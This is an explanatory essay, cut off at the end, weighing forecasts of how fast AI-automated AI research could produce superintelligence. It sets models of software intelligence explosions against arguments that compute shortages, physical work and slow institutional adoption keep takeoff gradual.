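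"How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" estimates a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These estimates cover only gains from software, so any growth in the number of chips would add further progress.

Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year. Three years of progress is then a thousandfold gain, the same as the ten doublings in the table. By Davidson's earlier figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were about a factor of a hundred apart, so a thousandfold gain is one and a half steps of that size. It is unclear whether that much progress beyond a human-level researcher would produce superintelligence, but ten years of progress, a ten-billionfold gain, very likely would.

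But software may not have that much room to improve. Any given piece of thinking must require some minimum amount of computation, and progress has to slow as algorithms approach that minimum. If the limit were a millionfold improvement over the starting point, it would rule out ten years of progress whatever the value of *r*, but it would not change the three-year result.

Davidson estimated the ceiling by asking people how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains might be, then had others review the answers. One reviewer thought further fundamental improvements were possible, and Davidson included them to avoid biasing the estimate downwards. When a commenter criticised this part, he agreed that the estimates were "especially speculative" and that the true uncertainty was far wider than in the simulations. He accepted that a wider range would make very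 dramatic explosions more likely. It would also make explosions that stop early more likely.

If chips can improve too, effective compute has much more room to grow. Davidson and colleagues thought it could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

### Coding, research taste and experiments

The simple equation treats all research labour as the same, but the AI Futures Model separates programming from judgement about which experiments to run. It does so because a company with an unlimited supply of programmers would still have to wait for its experiments to finish, whereas better judgement would let it get more out of each one.

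In the model, a company's research effort is its research taste multiplied by the rate at which it completes experiments. That rate depends on coding labour and the computing power set aside for experiments. Each additional coder helps less, partly because people and AI copies working in parallel get in each other's way. In the standard settings, a tenfold increase in coding labour has only about a threefold effect, before accounting for the shortage of experiments. Research effort then drives software progress through the same kind of equation as before, with a β that accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

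The AI Futures Project divides the path into three stages:

1. **Coding.** AI takes over more and more programming tasks as effective compute grows, until the company reaches the Automated Coder (AC). This speeds up research, but the supply of experiments limits the gain.
2. **Research taste.** AI's taste improves until the company reaches the SAR milestone. This stage goes quickly if AI already had good taste when it learned to code, or if its taste improves quickly with further training.
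3. **The explosion.** AI researchers improve themselves until they reach the limits of intelligence. Superintelligence comes somewhere along the way. The forecasters define it as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all intellectual tasks.

Taste matters most because a fixed stock of chips does not limit it in the same way. In the standard settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much out of an experiment as the median researcher. As effective compute grows, the AI's taste improves along this scale and then surpasses that of the best humans. The company replaces the researchers the AI can outdo, starting with the weakest, so its average taste rises slowly at first and much faster once everyone relies on the AI.

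This gives a new version of the condition that *r* exceed 1. Suppose each doubling of effective compute brings *m* doublings of research taste. With coding and chips held constant, the growth rate of software is proportional to its level raised to the power *m* − β. If *m* is greater than β, better taste alone makes each doubling of software take less time than the last, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity.

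With Eli Lifland's settings, this happened in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the acceleration was at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model. In the median case, each doubling of research speed instead took 20% longer than the one before. That implies a ratio of *m* to β of about 0.8, compared with Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 for *r*. The two groups that have modeled the loop most carefully therefore have central estimates on opposite sides of 1. In the earlier table, a value of 0.8 gave a takeoff of five years, and 1.2 gave one of 17 months.

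Progress continues even when the ratio is below 1, because more chips become available and coding automation still helps a little. Many simulations without a taste-only singularity therefore also reached superintelligence fairly soon. The median simulation took about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Other outcomes ranged from superintelligence a few months after the superhuman researcher to an intelligence explosion that stalled and needed more chips to continue.

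When the model came out in December 2025, Lifland thought the takeoff it predicted was too slow. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, as well as the possibility that a company with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He put the probability of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. For getting there in less than a year, his estimate was 30%, only slightly above the model's 26%. So even within the project most associated with fast takeoff, one of the main forecasters thought a takeoff of under a year was less likely than not.

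The estimates for research taste also rest on weak evidence. The forecasters based their estimate of how fast AI's taste would improve on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. They checked their assumption about how much better the best researchers are against a survey of twelve people. No data exist beyond the human range. If the human pattern continued, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about fifty times as much out of each experiment, but nobody knows whether ideas that much better exist.

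Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, and he expected little evidence in the following year that would settle the matter. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of particular parameters.

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which gives critics a lot to dispute. METR built a simpler model with eight parameters that leaves out both full coding automation and superhuman research taste. In most of its simulations, AI still became between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, and research output became 300 to 3,000 times as high. But these gains were spread over most of a decade, so the most debatable parts of the AI Futures Model are needed for a takeoff within months, though not for very large gains from automated research.

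### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

The argument became more urgent in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was the main reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what that estimate would imply about the researchers.

Effective compute grows at the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. If software normally supplies between half and two thirds of that growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it came from AI.

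Cotra also assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that software progress rises with the square root of labour. Speeding up software progress two- to threefold then requires a four- to ninefold researcher uplift.

That would be enough only at the start. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the company cannot hire people much faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep up the new pace. Cotra guessed that after several months the uplift would have to be about tenfold. Giving each researcher nine assistants would not achieve that, since a team of ten does not do ten times as much useful work per hour as one person.

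If such researchers build an AI that speeds them up further, the acceleration compounds, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But by her arithmetic, which uses the square-root rule, another tenfold rise in uplift would speed up software only about threefold, and the growing difficulty of the research would offset part of that gain. So uplift has to keep rising very steeply for the overall pace to increase at all.

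With β at 1 and constant labour, the growth rate halves every time software efficiency doubles, so a single improvement in research tools would give a burst of progress that soon faded. A year of sustained faster progress is therefore more informative than a brief spurt. If chips and easier research problems do not explain it, AI's contribution must have kept growing.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI contributed a factor of 1.7 to the speed-up. They then kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched this estimate. In the median remaining run, AI's research taste had already reached that of a median human researcher by September 2026, and the superhuman AI researcher followed within months. When they also required AI's contribution to have been only 1.2 in May, the superhuman AI researcher arrived later, because this ruled out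 the runs in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

They also reported that in a toy model by Davidson, superintelligence arrives in about a year if there is a software-only singularity. In the earlier example with *r* at 1.2, ten doublings fit into a year if the first takes two months instead of three. If *r* is below 1, there is no software-only singularity and the toy model's forecast does not apply.

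Davidson updated strongly on METR's estimate towards an early date for fully automated AI research, because AI was already better at the work, and improving faster, than he had realised. He updated only moderately towards an explosion afterwards. He explained the difference by splitting the loop into three links: a higher capabilities index gives more research labour, more labour gives more total research effort, and more effort raises the index again.

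He now thought the link from capabilities to labour was much stronger, since a moderate rise in the index had brought a large rise in useful labour. He also became slightly more optimistic about the link from research effort back to capabilities. Some of the recent speed-up had come from progress being easier than before, as with reinforcement learning. He argued that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should become even more optimistic about this second link, because something must have made progress faster.

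That does not quite follow, because progress can become easier temporarily. Companies began expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base, and Kokotajlo had already pointed out in December 2025 that they could not keep expanding it at the same rate once it took up most of their training compute. Such a burst of progress would raise a historical estimate of *r* but would be little help in forecasting its value a year later.

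Davidson learned least about the remaining link, from labour to total research effort. Labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power, which he thought ruled out the strongest bottleneck views he had seen economists defend. It did not rule out a later shortage, which he had always considered the most plausible kind. He still called an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

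## The case that computing power and physical work keep takeoff gradual

The case for a gradual takeoff centres on a possibility that Davidson left open, that computing power will run short later on. Its proponents mostly accept that AI will transform the world, but they doubt that a company could get from human-level AI researchers to superintelligence using only the chips it already has. The best known are Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to work at the research group Epoch AI, and Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer.

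### Ideas need chips

Most new ideas for training AI don't work, and researchers usually find out by training a model with them. Suppose a company has a hundred researchers and enough chips for a hundred experiments a month. It adds 900 AI researchers, each as good as a human one, without buying any chips. The company now has ten times as many ideas but can still test only a hundred a month, or fewer, because the AI researchers need chips to run on.

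The new researchers can still help by picking the best hundred ideas, catching mistakes before a run starts and studying the results more carefully. But the next 900 will add less than the first, and eventually most of them will be waiting to use the chips.

Experiments already use most of the computing power that companies devote to research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power on experiments in 2024 and 10% on final training runs. But researchers were scarce and expensive that year, so we can't tell from this figure how a company would work if AI could do their thinking at almost no cost.

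### How well thinking replaces experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If computing power becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company minimizing its costs will use about 20% more computing power per researcher if the elasticity is 2, but only about 5% more if it is 0.5. Inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1, complements (like buses and drivers) when it is below 1, and neutral when it is exactly 1.

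The bottleneck formula Davidson used shows how much this matters. He set ρ to −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of two thirds. The table gives total research effort relative to its starting level when labour grows and computing power stays fixed, with the two weighted equally.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (substitutes) | 4.6 | 36 | No limit |
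| 1 (neutral) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2/3 (Davidson's setting) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.1 (strong complements) | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

A tenfold rise in labour produces fairly similar results in the first three rows. The results diverge only later, so a company could see large gains from its first AI researchers and still be close to a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when research on a fixed stock of chips could accelerate without limit. If the elasticity is above 1, *r* must exceed 1, the familiar condition. If it is exactly 1, only labour's share of the work counts. An *r* of 1.2, measured while labour and computing power grew together, then falls to 0.6 if labour's share is half. If the elasticity is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas become easier to find as they accumulate. But in that case, a constant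 number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion too, which they consider fairly implausible.

The shortage of experiments is the best argument against a software-only explosion, because it would stop AI researchers even if they were brilliant and unlimited in number.

A ceiling on research effort could still allow a fast takeoff, however, if it were high enough. A fast takeoff doesn't require an explosion in this mathematical sense, which goes on for ever. With an elasticity of two thirds, research effort could still quadruple in the table, or rise a hundredfold if experiments had a weight of only a tenth. A hundredfold rise might be enough to reach superintelligence before the ceiling mattered.

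### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate the elasticity from company data. They compiled 27 company-years of figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how much computing power the companies used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of computing power. This gave an estimated elasticity of 2.58, which supports the case for a software explosion.

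They then measured computing power by the number of full-size experiments each company could run, dividing its research computing power by the amount it used for training. A company with larger models may need larger experiments, because a result from a small model may not hold for a big one. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinkers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

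Both estimates start from the fact that wages made up a shrinking share of spending over the decade. One uses the price of a single calculation, which was falling sharply, so companies appear to have moved their money towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace people. The other uses the price of a full-size experiment, which was rising faster than wages because training runs were growing so much. On that measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

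There is reason to doubt both estimates. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the first estimate roughly unchanged, but it didn't. The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

The second estimate uses worse data. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was a third of its training computing, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. They acknowledge that the result could therefore be "badly wrong". Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI implies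 nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

Even perfect data would only cover the combinations of people and chips that companies have used. A company with a million AI researchers would be far outside that range. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model from October, leaves compute bottlenecks to future research. Any value forecasters use for this elasticity is still mostly a guess.

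### Algorithms that need scale

A shortage of computing power for training could also slow software progress. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 finding that algorithms had improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. In their extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but quality counts only up to the level of training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. If automated researchers then raise algorithm quality to 10,000 but training compute stays at 100, capability doesn't change.

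But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because those were what companies were paying for. A company with a fixed stock of chips and millions of AI researchers would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well at its current scale. People have searched much less for those, so past progress may be a poor guide to how many exist.

Data could also run short. In Erdil's version of the argument, the supplies of chips and real (non-synthetic) data both stay roughly fixed. Some researchers think most of what people call algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Automated researchers could probably help, for instance by designing new tasks for models to practise on, but they can't produce another internet's worth of human writing.

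### Smaller experiments and better choices

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* addresses the sceptics' focus on hardware. The usual answer is that better software doesn't require new factories. That addresses slow manufacturing, but it doesn't explain how researchers would overcome the limit on how many experiments existing chips can run.

One way around the computing bottleneck is to run smaller experiments. If a model a thousandth of the size gives a reliable answer, the company can run a thousand experiments with the computing power it would have used for one. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model of growth and find that a fixed saving does not change whether growth explodes. The company makes a large gain once, and then the number of experiments limits it again. To keep escaping the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting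 better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones. They may well do so for a while, but this requires much more than just running smaller experiments.

A more promising reply is that AI could choose better experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as the same, so a brilliant researcher counts as just one more worker. In the AI Futures Model, research taste, or judgement about which experiments to run, multiplies what the company learns from each experiment. Suppose one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement. A researcher whose judgement raises that to one in five gets four times as many improvements from the same chips. Perfect judgement would give twenty times as many, and any further gain would have to come from bigger improvements. This doesn't show that AI will develop such judgement, but if it does, the table above understates what it could do with a fixed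 supply of chips.

METR found that Anthropic doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute, which makes it less likely that computing power and research labor are very strong complements. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if the number of chips were fixed.

### Naam's argument

Most of these arguments concern a future company that has handed all its research to AI. In September 2026, Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, looked at the feedback loop as it was then, and concluded that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His argument, which Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, later summarised, goes roughly as follows:

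1. AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, and it already helps to improve itself.
2. Real research is harder than benchmarks. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and measured progress falls well short of *AI 2027* and of forecasts based on time horizons.
3. Returns diminish, so each further rise in AI capability speeds up research by less.
4. There is no sign yet that AI progress is accelerating.
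5. Merely keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more computing power and money.
6. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.
7. The loop from better AI to better research and back is therefore too weak to sustain itself, let alone run away.

Naam still expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

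He points to the model by Cunningham and colleagues to gauge the strength of the loop. In this model, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. In recent years efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled annually, which implies that research effort must double after each doubling of efficiency to keep progress going at the same rate. Each 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to sustain that rate.

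Cunningham and colleagues estimated AI's contribution by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start of the period between the two releases and a fourfold one at the end, as Anthropic's staff had reported in a survey. That works out to a speed-up of about 9% per point, which is too little.

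The gap between 9% and 15% is less than a factor of two, so Naam's "5 to 10 times" holds only with a lower estimate of AI's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only the work that people do. If staff account for a third of research spending, a fourfold gain for staff raises total research effort by only about 1.6 times. That is 3% per point, a fifth of the 15% the loop requires.

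Faster algorithmic progress could reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues assumed a factor of 3 a year, but the estimates they list range from 1.5 to 10. At a factor of 10, with research inputs still tripling, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the original 9% would be enough. They call their calculation very rough, say that AI's contribution per point has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

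The fourth step of Naam's argument was soon out of date. Six weeks after the essay, METR reported the faster pace at Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is near, accept that progress has accelerated but point out that each unit of progress now costs more. Their point is sound, but rising costs alone do little to rule out a fast takeoff, because the case for one already assumes that ideas get harder to find.

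A bigger problem is that Naam measured the loop while people were still doing much of the work. People who expect a fast takeoff would also predict a weak loop at that stage, because needing human approval for every step slows everything down. His figures are good evidence that no runaway process had begun by September 2026, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation. The case for a gradual takeoff after that point depends on diminishing returns and the shortage of chips.

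### More agents on the same problem

In October, Naam (2026) returned to the subject in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubting that swarms (large numbers of AI agents working in parallel) would bring dramatic gains. According to *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord had just estimated that ten times as many agents achieve only as much as one agent with three to five times the computing budget. For example, a swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single agent, but could finish in half the time.

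This puts λ in the growth equation at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Ord had hoped for a lower figure, which would have made an explosion less likely. AI agents seem to get in each other's way about as much as people do, but a company can create far more of them. Ord's result therefore supports Naam's point about waste more than the conclusion Naam draws from it.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects models to become central to AI development, but also expects more loss and repetition as companies add agents and computing power. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. This reasonably describes how research tends to go. But the growth equation already includes both effects, as λ and β, and Lambert's argument would need estimates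 of their size to show that they are large enough to keep takeoff gradual.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Erdil discussed his doubts with Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026, and Patel (2026) published the conversation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

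Erdil said they disagreed mainly about the software-only singularity. This would require the loop to continue through many orders of magnitude before fizzling out, and it might then fit ten years of progress into six months. He thought the evidence was too weak to give this a high probability, and suggested 10 to 20% over the next three years.

Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. He expected progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and the weaknesses of current systems, such as needing far more data than a person does, to disappear fairly quickly. So he treats the shortage of data as a problem that automated researchers will solve, whereas Erdil treats it as one of the limits on what they can do.

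Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot. Neither thought the gap between 20% and 50% was huge. Both thought either figure was high enough for society to need a serious plan, and that antagonising China was a mistake if a global treaty might be necessary. They disagreed more about how well very powerful AI would treat people, and about how reassuring it was that current systems mostly seem nice.

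Their forecasts for later years are much further apart. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. For 2027, Erdil predicted AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Full automation and AI that surpasses every expert are different milestones, so the 20% estimate and the 2040 date aren't directly comparable. But together they suggest that Erdil sees a real chance of a software explosion soon, and expects a much longer wait if it doesn't come, while the rest of the economy catches up.

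### Automating the factories too

In practice, companies will keep adding chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. Even if chips and researchers were perfect complements, research could still grow as fast as the supply of chips. But a company would have to use the new chips to run more experiments. If the size of its training runs and experiments grew as fast as its supply of chips, it could run no more of them than before.

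At that rate, capacity would grow a thousandfold in under six years. But companies can't pay for this indefinitely if the economy keeps growing at its usual pace. Spending that started at $1 trillion a year and tripled annually would exceed current world output within five years. Cheaper chips would help, but growth in computing power will eventually slow unless AI makes the economy grow faster.

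This leads to the full-stack version of takeoff, in which AI and robots also take over making chips, generating power, and building factories and more robots. Cotra's slow picture on Planned Obsolescence depends on this larger loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains why companies would invest heavily in it. If a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a professional, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Companies would spend trillions of dollars making more chips. They would also have their AI workers help make them, and the new chips would run more AI workers and train better ones.

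A loop of this kind could keep accelerating even if algorithms stopped improving. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, it does so if the effect of better AI on output, multiplied by the effect on AI of the chips and data bought with that output, exceeds 1. Nobody has good estimates of the first effect, because AI's measured effect on total output is still small.

Physical work would still take time. A chip factory takes years to build today, and although robots working around the clock could shorten that, concrete has to set and machines have to be delivered. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also by Ord, shows why such delays matter. Growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed for each pass through the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, growth can be faster than exponential but remain finite at every date.

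For example, suppose each round takes a year, and the rounds multiply the economy's productive capacity by 2, 4, 8 and 16. This takeoff counts as gradual because no round takes less than a year, but capacity grows about a thousandfold in four years, including sixteenfold in the last year.

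## The case that adoption and institutions set the pace

Robot-built factories would not transform much if regulators took five years to approve their products, or if nobody knew how to use them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such limits will set the pace of AI's effects, however quickly the technology improves. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

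Some readers took this for a prediction that AI would stall. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) corrected people who had warmed to the view because GPT-5 disappointed them. The two expect gradual effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither benchmark scores nor the strength of a new model can test their view. It has to be tested against what people and organisations do with AI once they have it.

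### From a new method to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages. In a talk with the same title as their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan described what slows each stage.

The path starts with the invention of new methods, such as large language models. Researchers slow this step by crowding into whatever approach is working and neglecting the alternatives.

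Innovation then turns methods into products. An AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Products also need to be reliable, and an AI travel agent that books the wrong flight one time in twenty is not much use. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation, Narayanan said that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Self-driving cars took decades partly because companies needed experience on the road to make the cars safe, but couldn't put many cars on the road until they were safe.

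Next, individuals have to adopt the product and learn what it is good for. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. But such barriers can fall quickly. When GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, use of thinking models rose sharply without users having to learn anything.

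The slowest stage is usually the last, in which organisations, laws and professions adapt to the technology. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor until they redesigned the building around many small motors. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years. Forecasters now project growth in radiology for decades, and Narayanan does not think this is because radiologists still beat AI at some skill.

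### What they concede about automated research

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor founded a research organisation with Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They reject the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also reject the opposite habit of treating existing institutions as fixed and making technology fit around them.

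Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where enthusiasts expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptics about trials, but also ask how trials could go faster. The question is sensible, but it makes the original forecast of "decades" less secure. If people can reform the institutions that slow AI down, and AI gives them a strong reason to, the delays of past technologies are only a rough guide to how long AI will take.

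Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more interested in AI that automates AI research. In 2025, they thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, and that such self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence anyway, because the obstacles lie outside the AI system. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if self-improvement arrived. A year later, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accepted that progress could speed up dramatically if the remaining bottlenecks in research prove easy to remove, which they doubt. In a study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents did all the engineering for two research projects, but experts rejected both of the resulting papers.

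If hard bottlenecks remain, they expect Amdahl's law to apply. Under this rule from computing, the parts of a job that nobody can speed up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If AI does half of the work of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by that much, research goes about nine times as fast, and at 99% it goes about fifty times as fast. The law favours a gradual takeoff only if a fairly large share of research stays at human speed.

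### More code, less software

Software is a good place to look for such bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compared what the two did next.

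Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and software releases by 30%. Eastwood noted in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate how agents working alone affect releases, so the 30% gain in releases should be compared with the 140% gain in commits. It is still much smaller.

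Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it at 0.25, far below the two thirds that Davidson assumed for AI research. In the formula Davidson used, with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 means that even unlimited output from AI would raise total output by only 26%.

They also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common from mid-2025, but ratings and downloads in the first three months suggest that people did not spend more time on new apps overall. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, including the code that AI companies use for research. Quartz (2026) pointed out that part of the gap may be a delay, since code can take months to ship and autonomous agents only became widely available in mid-2025.

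*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a closer study of a single software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, with a baseline of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

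The order itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, and the company came close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI tool spending, and even there, there was barely any gain in work on its older code.

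Ten months is a long time to carry out a management order, but it is very short compared with the time factories took to electrify. The company also got past its main bottleneck, which was reviewing changes. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check, so machines took over much of the checking, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise.

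Human review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds less human review where there are more signs of automation. Among developers running fleets of agents, the share of changes that another person formally reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30%. This may be creating problems that nobody has noticed yet. But it suggests that the elasticity of 0.25 partly reflects a choice to keep people at certain stages, and companies in a hurry can choose differently.

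### What economists expect

Economists expect the wider economy to change much more slowly than that one company did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists from October 2025 to February 2026. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario of very rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms every software engineer and runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

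Even assuming all this happened, the median economist projected American growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. The 80% range ran from 1% to 7%. At 7% a year, output takes about ten years to double, much longer than the four years in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. AI experts in the same survey projected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

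The economists mentioned the long delays before earlier technologies raised productivity, the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, and ageing populations. Some added that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a calculation that differences over AI capabilities account for 5.2% of the variance in their forecasts. The rest comes from different views of what a given level of AI would do to the economy, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor want people to argue about.

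The survey shows that economists widely share their view, but it is weak evidence that the view is right. The rapid scenario includes robots that can do every task in a factory, and such robots could build more robots. Growth would be as low as 3.5% in 2050 only if something held this process back for twenty years. Legal and political delays might do that. But factories were slow to electrify because people had to redesign and rewire them, and in this scenario machines could do both.

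### Signs of faster adoption

Programmers, at least, have adopted AI quickly. In a 2026 survey, more than 70% of developers said they used AI daily. At one company, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% in little over a year. Employers can also speed up adoption. Shopify told its staff that it expects everyone to use AI effectively, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

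Revenue from general AI systems was about $1 billion a year when Christiano wrote about it in 2023, and AI companies' revenue also grew rapidly in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that "deployment is not diffusion." They argue that how much people use a product, and what for, matters more than how many can use it. By that standard, revenue is much better evidence than a count of registered users, because businesses often pay according to use and tend to cancel tools they don't use.

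Still, AI revenue measures what customers spend on AI and is a poor measure of what they gain from it. If a firm's programmers make nearly three times as many code changes but release 30% more software, the firm has to pay for all the changes. And because revenue can triple every year while remaining a small part of world output, someone who believes AI is a normal technology could reasonably feel vindicated until shortly before AI dominated the economy.

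### A takeoff that needs no customers

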